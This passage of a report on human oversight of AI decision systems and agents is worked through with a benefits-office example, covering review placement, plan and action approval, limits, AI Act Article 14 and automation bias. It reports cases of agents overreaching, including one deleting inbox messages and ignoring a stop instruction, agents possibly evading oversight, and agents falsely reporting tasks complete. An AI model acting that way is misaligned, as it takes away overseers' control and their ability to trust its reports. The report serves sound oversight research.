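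*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tests the same automated checks at different points in a chain of AI agents. Of 346 errors, 60.7% survived with no checks, 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with a check after every hand-off. The comparison overstates the effect of placement because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected, whereas a caseworker reviewing after step 4 can correct the errors she finds.

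Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that with a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between them should never shrink as the work goes on. The proof assumes that each later review takes more work because the draft is longer. They tested schedules of three reviews over ten stages, with a language model playing the human. When an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, the sections averaged 5.06 out of 10 for quality with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, and 5.05 with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9, but the late schedule required 60% more reading. The difference in quality was larger on ten web pages, which scored 7.74 with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 and 6.58 with the late schedule.

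A benefits file takes about as long to review after step 4 as after step 2. If review time doesn't increase at later steps, Luo and Ding's model spaces the reviews almost evenly. The model also has no equivalent of the adverse decision, which caseworkers can use to locate most of the errors.

*Sherlock* (2025) places automated checks on the final steps first, then on the initial ones, and then on steps that combine many inputs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) finds that the best interval between checks is roughly the square root of the resources a check uses, measured in steps, divided by the error rate per step. If a check uses as many resources as four steps and 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval is 20 steps. At a 4% error rate, it is ten. The formula assumes a perfect check that uses the same resources however many steps it covers, so it suits an automatic test better than a caseworker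 reading a file.

### Prices, shifting error rates and confident mistakes

All these results depend on the price someone put on errors. The €600 for a wrongful adverse decision covers a missing payment, but not an eviction or the distress of a fraud accusation. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) priced content moderation mistakes by the customers a company would lose, which made a human review cost about 64% as much as an error. Pricing errors this way leaves out harm to the person an abusive post targets, unless that person is a customer who leaves.

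An office can avoid some of this by limiting errors instead of pricing them. Lindsay and Bishop's method likewise finds the cheapest plan that maintains a specified quality. If the limit were five wrongful adverse decisions a day, reviewing all 200 would meet it, because 4.8 would remain. But a limit on the total can hide who is affected, for example if most of the 4.8 involve people with several small jobs.

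The office can also ask whether the break-even price is plausible. Few people would say that wrongly stopping someone's benefit does less than €116 of harm, so the office can justify reviewing adverse decisions without settling on an exact price. The break-even price of €1,723 for the other 800 cases is much easier to dispute.

Error rates change too, for example when the provider updates the payslip reader. If errors against claimants tripled, caseworkers would notice within a day or two, because they would be making over 30 corrections a day instead of 11. If errors in claimants' favour tripled, the 40 random reviews would catch about eight a month instead of three, and the office might take weeks to be sure of the change. Some random reviews are still worth keeping to detect such changes, even though they serve no purpose under the all-or-nothing rule, which assumes the error rates are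 known. Mandroli and colleagues also point out that inspection does not improve the process that produces the defects, so the payslip reader would still need fixing.

Confident errors are harder to catch. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests AI systems that grade other systems' answers, counts the errors made at 90% confidence or more, because a trigger based on low confidence would miss them. Asking a model to explain itself may not help, since Bachar and colleagues found that written reasoning inflated confidence. A yearly bonus on a clean payslip is a likely example. The software reads the number correctly but misinterprets it, so its confidence could well be high. Caseworkers will still see the case if the decision is adverse. If the software treats weekly pay as monthly, however, the mistake favours the claimant, and caseworkers will probably see it only if it turns up in the random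 sample.

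## Workflows in which an AI agent chooses the steps

Every method so far has relied on the benefits office's six steps coming in the same order for every claimant. Suppose the office replaces its software with an AI agent told to settle each case correctly before the 22:00 payment run. The agent has tools for reading documents, searching payroll records, writing to claimants, changing case records and instructing the payment program, and it chooses the steps for each case as it goes.

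For one claimant, the agent reads a payslip, calculates an income figure and decides. For another, it starts from last month's figure, makes a decision, receives a letter and recalculates the income twice. If a caseworker must check the income "after step 2", she might approve the second claimant's first figure while the agent bases its final decision on the third. The agent might also refuse a claim over a missing document without ever calculating an income.

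Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) explain in *Agent-Native Applications* that programmers write most of a conventional application's behaviour in advance, whereas in an agent-native application, agents work out much of the behaviour at runtime and may change which tools and agents the application uses. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose specifying a "behavioral envelope" instead of a sequence of steps. The envelope sets out what the agents may do, how far the application may change and where work must pause for a person. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the agents' self-restraint.

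In the benefits office, the rule "no payment stops until a caseworker approves" works whichever steps the agent chose. The payment program should enforce the rule, as it would a hold point, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

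The office could also make the agent follow a fixed procedure. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this for process-driven tasks. The office could then use step numbers again, but it would lose much of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

### Approving the plan before it runs

With plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps and carries out none of them until a person agrees. A caseworker might see that the agent plans to compare a payslip with payroll records and to stop the payment if the income is over the limit. She can also notice missing steps, such as asking the claimant about an unusually large payment. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before it runs, so she could add that step.

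People seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Anthropic does not give the number of users or plans behind these figures. Programmers may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because the plan is dangerous.

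Plan approval fails when the agent departs from the plan, or when the plan is too general to show the mistake. The step "Calculate monthly income" looks sensible even if the agent is about to count a yearly bonus as monthly pay. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The office would therefore need software that compares each action with the approved plan and pauses the agent when the two differ.

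It would also take 1,000 of the 1,920 minutes that four caseworkers have in a day, assuming 1,000 plans at one minute each. The remaining 920 minutes are enough for 115 full reviews, well short of the 200 adverse decisions. The office could instead approve one plan for each common kind of case, but then nobody would have considered the individual claimant before the agent started.

### Approval by type of action

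The office can instead require approval for certain types of action, such as paying, sending or deleting, and let the agent read files freely. The caseworker sees one proposed action, such as stopping a €600 payment, with the reason for it, and the agent holds that action until she answers. If the office requires approval for every refusal, cut or stop, she has the same approval step for adverse decisions as before and gets about 200 requests a day.

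This works only if an action's type matches its effect. A tool called "update case" could correct a phone number or close an application. Yan built a classifier that labels tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 new tools, chosen partly for being ambiguous or high-stakes, it matched people's labels exactly 69% of the time and got the main action right 90% of the time. The labels don't depend on what the agent asks a tool to do each time, so both uses of "update case" would get the same one. An agent can also do harm through a type of action that seems safe, such as requesting a payslip when the application will close if nobody replies.

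Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action and another relied on an AI model to review them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

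The people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. The study counted anything outside the original request as overreach, so some people may have been happy with the extra actions.

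### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more informative controlled test, paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

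The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check. In a separate comparison, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

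In Yan's study, by contrast, people who approved each action did slightly better than the AI reviewer. They had only 18 requests, written in plain language, while a programmer may face hundreds of technical ones in a day. A caseworker with 50 refusals to approve falls between the two. The drop from 17% to 5% is a good reason to give her other work long before she reaches the fiftieth refusal.

A person reviewing an agent's permission requests may not notice her attention slipping. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners who answered a survey believed they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' results.

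Many people avoid some or all permission requests. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for some or all shell commands (text instructions to the computer), and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic began making the automated check the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

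An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026 when manual approval was still the default, measured how often users interrupted the agent. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is closer to a veto window than a gate. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, according to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki. Someone has to be watching to interrupt at that speed, so this method would not work for four caseworkers with 1,000 cases.

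### Limits, and harmless actions that add up

A limit lets the agent act freely up to a set amount or number of actions. If the agent tries to exceed the limit, software blocks the action and sends it to the caseworker, who sees nothing before then.

Suppose the office lets the agent deduct up to €75 a month for any one debt. A claimant with a €600 monthly benefit owes money for an old overpayment, an emergency advance and a second overpayment. The agent deducts €40, €50 and €60. Each deduction is reasonable and within the limit, but together they take €150, a quarter of her income. A limit of €100 a month on a claimant's total deductions would block the third. The caseworker should then see all three, because it may be better to change one of the others.

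The office should count deductions by claimant, not by agent. If one agent handled overpayments and another handled advances, each could stay within its own limit while the claimant's total deductions were too high. Nannini and colleagues cite a similar danger in cybersecurity, where several agents can carry out an attack whose individual parts look harmless.

Some harms are visible only when decisions about many people are looked at together. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full diary, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students asking for supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. She would never have agreed to that pattern, and no single refusal reveals it. In the benefits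 office, the agent might ask self-employed claimants for one more document whenever their earnings look irregular. Each request would be sensible, yet self-employed people could end up waiting two weeks longer than everyone else. A spending limit would not catch this. The office would have to compare waiting times between groups, and it can compare only the groups it has thought of.

A limit can also apply to signs of trouble, such as blocked actions. If the automated check in Claude Code blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

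### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also pause and ask a question. The agent chooses which work to hold, and the caseworker sees what it tells her. Answering can be a good use of her time, since she may need only a minute to read a blurred payslip that would otherwise lead to a wrongful refusal. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (ai-agent-economy) reports that, in the February study, Claude Code stopped for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. This comparison doesn't show whether it asked about the right cases.

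Relying on the agent to ask has the same weakness as confidence triggers, because an agent that confidently misreads a bonus is unlikely to ask about it. Nannini and colleagues add that training may have rewarded an agent for evading oversight, so it might avoid asking even if its instructions require it. They also cite tests in which deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed otherwise. The office therefore can't assume a case is sound because the agent didn't ask about it. It needs some triggers outside the agent, such as software that sends every unexplained jump in income to a caseworker.

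### Rules that the office revises

People can also do most of their oversight before and after the agent works. In Baum and Laux's taxonomy of human roles this is the anticipatory role, and Baum and colleagues develop it for agents. The person in charge writes what they call a "normative agenda", lets the agent work within it, inspects the results and revises it. An agenda for the benefits office might contain:

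- **Purposes:** Pay people what they are entitled to, even if that means finishing fewer cases.
- **Boundaries:** The agent may search payroll records but may not contact employers.
- **Considerations:** People with irregular earnings should not find it harder to prove their entitlement than others do.
- **Escalation triggers:** A caseworker takes over before any adverse decision and before a third request for documents.

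Software blocks actions outside the boundaries, and the triggers bring in a caseworker. Otherwise nobody looks at a case while the agent works on it. At the end of the week, the team leader sees a record of many cases together. If self-employed claimants are waiting longer, she can tell the agent to accept a bank statement instead of the extra document.

Baum and colleagues identify four ways this can fail: the team leader leaves something important out of the rules, the software represents them incorrectly, the agent doesn't follow them, or nobody reads the results carefully. They also warn that inspection can become a ritual, and that even a million machine-readable justifications are useless if no person can read them. Even when everything works, the self-employed claimants will already have waited when the team leader corrects the rule.

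Yan's results also suggest that people put off the decision by choosing "ask". An office will probably do better than someone setting rules alone for the first time, because its staff can discuss the rules and try them on old cases before the agent uses them.

### Holding only what depends on an approval

An agent that stops all work while it waits for a person's answer soon becomes a bottleneck, and Nannini and colleagues worry that organisations would respond by reducing oversight. They propose software that traces how the agent's planned actions depend on one another. The software would hold only the actions that use the output of the one awaiting approval and let the agent continue with the rest. After the person decides, the software would check the held actions against current information before any of them ran.

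Suppose that at 14:00 the agent submits a request to stop a claimant's payment because her income looks too high. It has planned four other actions in her case.

| Planned action | Does it depend on the stop? | What happens at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the claimant that her benefit has ended | Yes | Waits |
| Tell the housing office that her benefit has ended | Yes | Waits |
| Record her new phone number | No | Goes ahead |
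| Refund her €30 fare to a job interview | No | Goes ahead |

At 17:00 the claimant writes to explain that the extra money was a yearly bonus. A caseworker who opened the file at 16:55 approves the stop at 17:03 without seeing the letter. The second check should find the letter before either message goes out. The office should apply the same check to the stop and return the case to the caseworker.

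The proposal follows outputs, so it can miss other actions based on the same mistaken input. If the agent also plans to increase the claimant's debt repayments because of the same income figure, that increase would go ahead because it doesn't depend on the stop. The office should therefore also hold any adverse action that uses the same figure.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints. The May 2026 version of its framework, updated in June, lists four kinds:

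- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases

The framework also calls for a short request that makes the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects. IMDA also advises organisations to monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, which would reveal, for example, a caseworker who approves 50 refusals in ten minutes.

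One of its case studies is Dayos, a company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rates, so it shows that a company can run such a scheme, but not how safe the scheme is.

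The benefits office could sort its agent's actions in a similar way.

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read a file or search payroll records | The agent goes ahead and the software logs it |
| Ask a claimant for a document | A caseworker takes over before the third request |
| Start or continue a payment | The agent goes ahead, and caseworkers review a random sample |
| Deduct money for a debt | A caseworker approves anything that takes the monthly total above €100 |
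| Refuse, cut or stop a benefit | A caseworker approves every case |
| Change the bank account for a payment | Only a caseworker can do this |

Reviewing the 200 adverse decisions leaves caseworkers time for 40 other reviews a day. Those 40 would have to cover large deductions, document requests, bank changes and the random sample. If there are more than 40 to review, the office should lower the agent's limits or hire someone, since caseworkers who hurry through every request will catch fewer problems.

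### Can people oversee an agent as Article 14 requires?

An agent that decides on benefits would almost certainly be high-risk under the AI Act, because the Commission's draft guidelines classify linked actions together. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. The powers it lists are useful only if people can follow the system's actions in real time and it is technically possible to halt or reverse them. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for that, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An emergency switch that responds to particular events works only if someone has anticipated those events. Rolling back requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

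In the benefits office, much of this control is still available. Payments leave once a day through a program that the office runs, and that program can refuse to stop a payment unless a caseworker has approved it. She doesn't need to keep up with the agent's reasoning, because she can read the payslip and reach her own conclusion. The objection is stronger for messages. If the agent could write to landlords or employers, it might send 300 letters before anyone noticed a mistake, and nobody could recall them. How much control people have therefore depends heavily on which tools they give the agent.

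Article 14(4) also leaves room for proportionality, and Nannini and colleagues share the narrower reading, under which the provider's risk assessment usually determines whether a person must intervene before an action. But Article 14(3) ties oversight to risk and autonomy, so a provider can hardly argue that oversight is disproportionate because its agent is too fast to oversee. If nobody can oversee a high-risk agent effectively, the more natural conclusion is that the provider may not sell it for that use. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

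Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act does not require deployers to carry out the oversight measures providers specify. That seems too strong, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. Their argument is more convincing where the instructions are vague, or where oversight would require the deployer to build complex systems.

Baum and colleagues argue that rules set beforehand can help meet Article 14. People who can compare the agent's record with the rules can monitor the agent and spot anomalies, as point (a) requires. Rules that include reasons help people interpret the agent's output, as point (c) requires. The ability to revise the rules, together with triggers and technical limits, supports the powers to override and stop the agent under points (d) and (e).

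The first two links are plausible. The third depends almost entirely on the triggers and limits, because revising a rule on Friday doesn't override a refusal made on Tuesday, and point (d) concerns "any particular situation". Baum and colleagues accept that rules complement intervention but cannot replace it. Rules that nobody revisits after launch would also fit poorly with Article 14(1), which requires oversight while the system is in use.

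Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their conditions, and they conclude that organisations should defer high-risk deployments until agents do. They leave open whether deploying one sooner would breach Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues are also pessimistic about overseeing today's high-risk agents, but they want policymakers to change course.

Baum and colleagues also assume that one person is in charge of the agent, and they leave institutions to later work. In the benefits office, the team leader would write the rules, four caseworkers would respond to the triggers, and a provider might have built the limits. If self-employed claimants waited two weeks too long, each of these people could blame another, so before the agent starts work the office would have to name who is accountable for the rules.

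## Writing down an intervention point and testing it

The benefits office has planned its reviews assuming that a caseworker catches 70% of the errors she sees. Experiments suggest that this figure could easily be too high, and that the true one depends heavily on how the office sets up the review. The office therefore needs to write down in detail what happens at its intervention point, then test whether caseworkers catch errors there.

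### How well people catch errors

People tend to miss things they seldom encounter, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, even though the researchers had told them the percentage. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

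About 8% of the office's adverse decisions are wrong (16 of 200), so its caseworkers face similarly rare errors. If they missed the same share as the students did, they would catch about eight a day instead of the 11 the office expects. The comparison is rough, because the students judged single images without suggestions from software, while a caseworker has eight minutes to review a file.

Adding more students and taking a majority vote slightly increased the misses. If each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* when *p* is below one half. The office should therefore not settle second reviews by majority. If either of two reviewers can send a decision back, the second can only reduce the misses, though she will also question more decisions that were correct.

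The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether people flag it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation. A benefits screen would create the same imbalance in effort if confirming a refusal took one click but cancelling it required a written explanation.

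Warning people that a model may lead them to discriminate may not do much to stop them from following its advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants in that group followed its advice as often as those in the second group followed the fair model's.

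The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants also overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Warning the benefits office's caseworkers that the fraud score may be biased would probably help little without such guidance.

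Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or subtly defective. They were often highly confident even when they missed the subtle defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. The misread yearly bonus is a subtle defect.

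But the right help can improve a review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that gives citations to people reviewing default judgments, which courts issue against someone who has not responded to a claim. With the tool, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address and 62% fewer about the balance of the debt, probably because they could use the citations to find the evidence. If a similar tool cut the office's reviews from eight minutes to six, its four caseworkers could do 320 a day instead of 240.

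The office can't simply adopt any of these percentages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that empirical research on oversight consists mainly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that few studies follow people at their normal work. The studies are more useful for choosing what to change about a review than for predicting how many errors it will catch.

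### What reduces automation bias

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), psychologists attribute automation bias mainly to misplaced attention. People who expect the software to be right look less carefully for signs that it is wrong. Tiredness, a heavy workload, a complex task, poor training and a badly designed screen can all contribute. Experience does not reliably prevent it. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were.

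The best remedy for the benefits office is to have the caseworker reach her own conclusion before she sees the software's. She then has to read the payslip, because she has no figure to agree with. This takes time, so it suits work that can wait a few minutes better than an emergency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends requiring a reason both for agreeing and for disagreeing with the software. That would remove the imbalance in effort that Beck and colleagues found, provided the two reasons take about as long to write.

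Training works better if it includes real failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards. Its checklist also says organisations should periodically test people's decisions without the software and rotate staff between tasks.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more damage when they came with simple explanations. Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get the answer right. If a misread bonus led to a refusal, the explanation "income above the limit" would be clear but would not help anyone find the mistake.

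Providers can also overcorrect. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider might comply with Article 14 by encouraging overseers to distrust the software, for example by displaying doubts about every result. Caseworkers might then cancel correct decisions. A provider might also assume that putting a notice on the screen is enough to meet the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article should require measures that actually reduce the bias, and the experiment with hiring and lending professionals is a good reason to agree.

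### Can a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues from earlier evidence that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies still give the public a false sense of security and let an agency defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. The agency and its supplier can then avoid the question of whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

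IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch them. But many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the system's reputation, even when the operator had little control over the failure. The legal scholar Melanie Fink is also concerned that overseers of AI will take the blame in this way. In the benefits office, the caseworker whose name is on the refusal would answer for what the system did.

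Blaming only the nearest person can also leave the cause in place. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised her distraction, but they also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was supervising the car, a problem that replacing her would not have fixed.

Defenders of oversight can reply to Green that the AI Act does not let human review substitute for decent software. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that persist despite them. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on someone enforcing the other requirements. Green's own proposal also keeps people in the process. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, produce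 evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises, leads to similar demands. Laux would design oversight assuming that overseers will sometimes be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify the system in writing, rotate the people who supervise it, have several people decide together, and test their oversight and publish the results. Courts could hold the organisations to account.

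The EDPS wants organisations to investigate the causes of a failure instead of looking for someone to blame. If a controller misses an alert, the organisation should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle. An investigation helps only if the office has recorded what the caseworker could see and do at the time.

Green seems right that having a reviewer doesn't justify adopting a system until someone has shown that the review works. The evidence suggests that reviews can work, since the people checking default judgments became faster and more accurate with help. An office can find out whether a particular review works, but only if it has first decided exactly what the review consists of.

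### A specification for the adverse decisions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting oversight. It covers the people involved and their authority, the signals they receive, how they decide and what they can do. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two overseers might each leave the work to the other.

The table below applies the same approach to one intervention point, the gate for the 200 adverse decisions in step 4. Its nine entries are the minimum someone needs to build the gate, work at it and test it.

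| Entry | What the office writes | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the workflow | After the software proposes a decision and before step 5 sends the notice | Provider builds the hold, office connects it to the payment program |
| Trigger | Every proposal to refuse, cut or stop a benefit, or to close an application over a missing document | Provider, using the office's list of adverse outcomes |
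| Information shown | First the payslips, last month's income, document requests and replies. The software's figure and reasons appear after the caseworker enters her own total | Provider designs the screen, office supplies the records |
| Role and authority | The caseworker named on the rota decides, and answers for the income figure. She needs nobody's permission to overrule the software | Office only |
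| Actions available | Confirm, change the amount, cancel, ask for a document or pass the case to the team leader, who can pause all adverse decisions | Provider builds them, office decides who may use them |
| Time allowed | Eight minutes on average and at most 50 adverse cases each a day. After 21:50 an answer is too late for that night's payment | Office, with the software's delays from the provider |
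| If nobody answers | The notice stays on hold and the case goes to the front of the next day's queue. Existing claimants get their usual payment, and new applicants in urgent need can get an emergency advance | Office chooses the rule, provider builds it |
| State after a stop | Usual payments continue, no adverse notice leaves, claimants' deadlines are on hold and every case has a recorded status | Office defines it, provider and office build it |
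| Records | The software's proposal, the caseworker's total and reasons, the final decision, the documents she opened, the times and the software version | Provider builds the log, office decides who reads it |

Suppose a claimant earns €900 a month and her payslip also shows a yearly bonus of €2,400. The caseworker spreads the bonus over 12 months and enters €1,100. The screen then shows the software's figure, €3,300. She sees that the two figures differ and cancels the refusal with a one-line reason. If she had seen €3,300 first, she might have checked only that €900 and €2,400 add up to it.

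If only adverse cases reach her, she knows that the software recommends refusing, cutting or stopping the benefit, even when the figure is hidden. The office could mix its 40 spare reviews, which cover other kinds of case, into the same queue without labelling them. One case in six would then not be adverse, and she would have a little more reason to keep an open mind.

The entry on authority can easily fail in practice. Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019, and its advisers could override the result. The EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The office should therefore also write down that it doesn't rate caseworkers on how many cases they close or how rarely they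 overrule the software.

### What only the office can fill in

A provider can build the screen, the buttons and the log, and tell the office how the software tends to fail, but it can't know how many caseworkers the office will have on duty or how a manager will react to the tenth override of the day. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), law firm DLA Piper's commentary on the EDPS checklist, makes the same division, with deployers controlling who reviews decisions, how much time and training reviewers get, and how the organisation measures their productivity.

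Those are also among the main causes of automation bias, yet Article 14 mentions automation bias only in a duty on providers. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a matching duty into the training and support that Article 26 requires of deployers, but the wording does not settle this. An office that waited for the provider to deal with automation bias would overlook the workload, which the provider cannot change.

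The office can use the table when it buys the software. Before signing, it should find out whether the supplier can hide the income figure until the caseworker has entered her own, and whether the supplier can say how long a cancellation takes to reach the payment program. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers, probably including a public benefits office, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, so the table may also save work later.

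### Forced errors

AESIA, the Spanish agency, suggests testing overseers with a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that makes the software deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before launch, and again for training, to see who notices the errors. In AESIA's benefits example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the error, mark it as wrong and enter the right amount.

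AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could become a real one. But people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Airport scanners avoid this problem by inserting fictional images of weapons and other threats into the normal stream of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately showing the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this harms neither the people affected by decisions nor the operators' performance. The benefits office could add invented claimants to the live queue if the payment program and the notice system could not act on them.

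If half of the test cases contain errors, caseworkers will expect errors and find more of them than they would at the real rate of 8%. But at 8%, the office needs 250 test cases to include 20 errors, and reviewing them would take all four caseworkers slightly more than a full day. Even then, if they caught 14 of the 20, or 70%, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 48% to 85%. With 200 errors the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%, but the test would take more than ten days. Planting two or three invented cases a day and adding up the results over several months is more practical.

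Training may work better with a higher proportion of errors. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Of the images that counted, 20% were cancerous. These were mixed with practice images that came with feedback, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. People whose practice images were 50% cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells. The office could therefore train caseworkers on a set of files in which half are wrong, and measure their performance on a set with the usual 8%.

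### Timed drills

A forced-error test shows whether a caseworker notices a mistake, but not whether her answer arrives in time. A drill should measure every term in the timing inequality, from when the case enters the queue to when the payment program confirms the change. The EDPS checklist includes measuring the accuracy and speed of responses to planted anomalies.

The office could run one drill on a copy of its system at 21:30, with one caseworker absent and twice the usual number of stops on the list. It would record when someone noticed, how long the team leader took to pause the adverse decisions, and whether the usual payments still went out. In another drill, nobody would answer a case until after 21:50. If the payment program then stopped an existing claimant's money, the office would know that the response written under "if nobody answers" had never been built.

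### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of the software's proposals that caseworkers change. Offices like it because the log supplies it free of charge. If caseworkers never overrule a correct proposal,

**override rate = error rate × detection rate**

so the same result can come from good software with careful reviewers or from bad software with careless ones. Suppose two offices each review 200 adverse decisions and change four.

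| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong proposals that caseworkers catch | 4 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |
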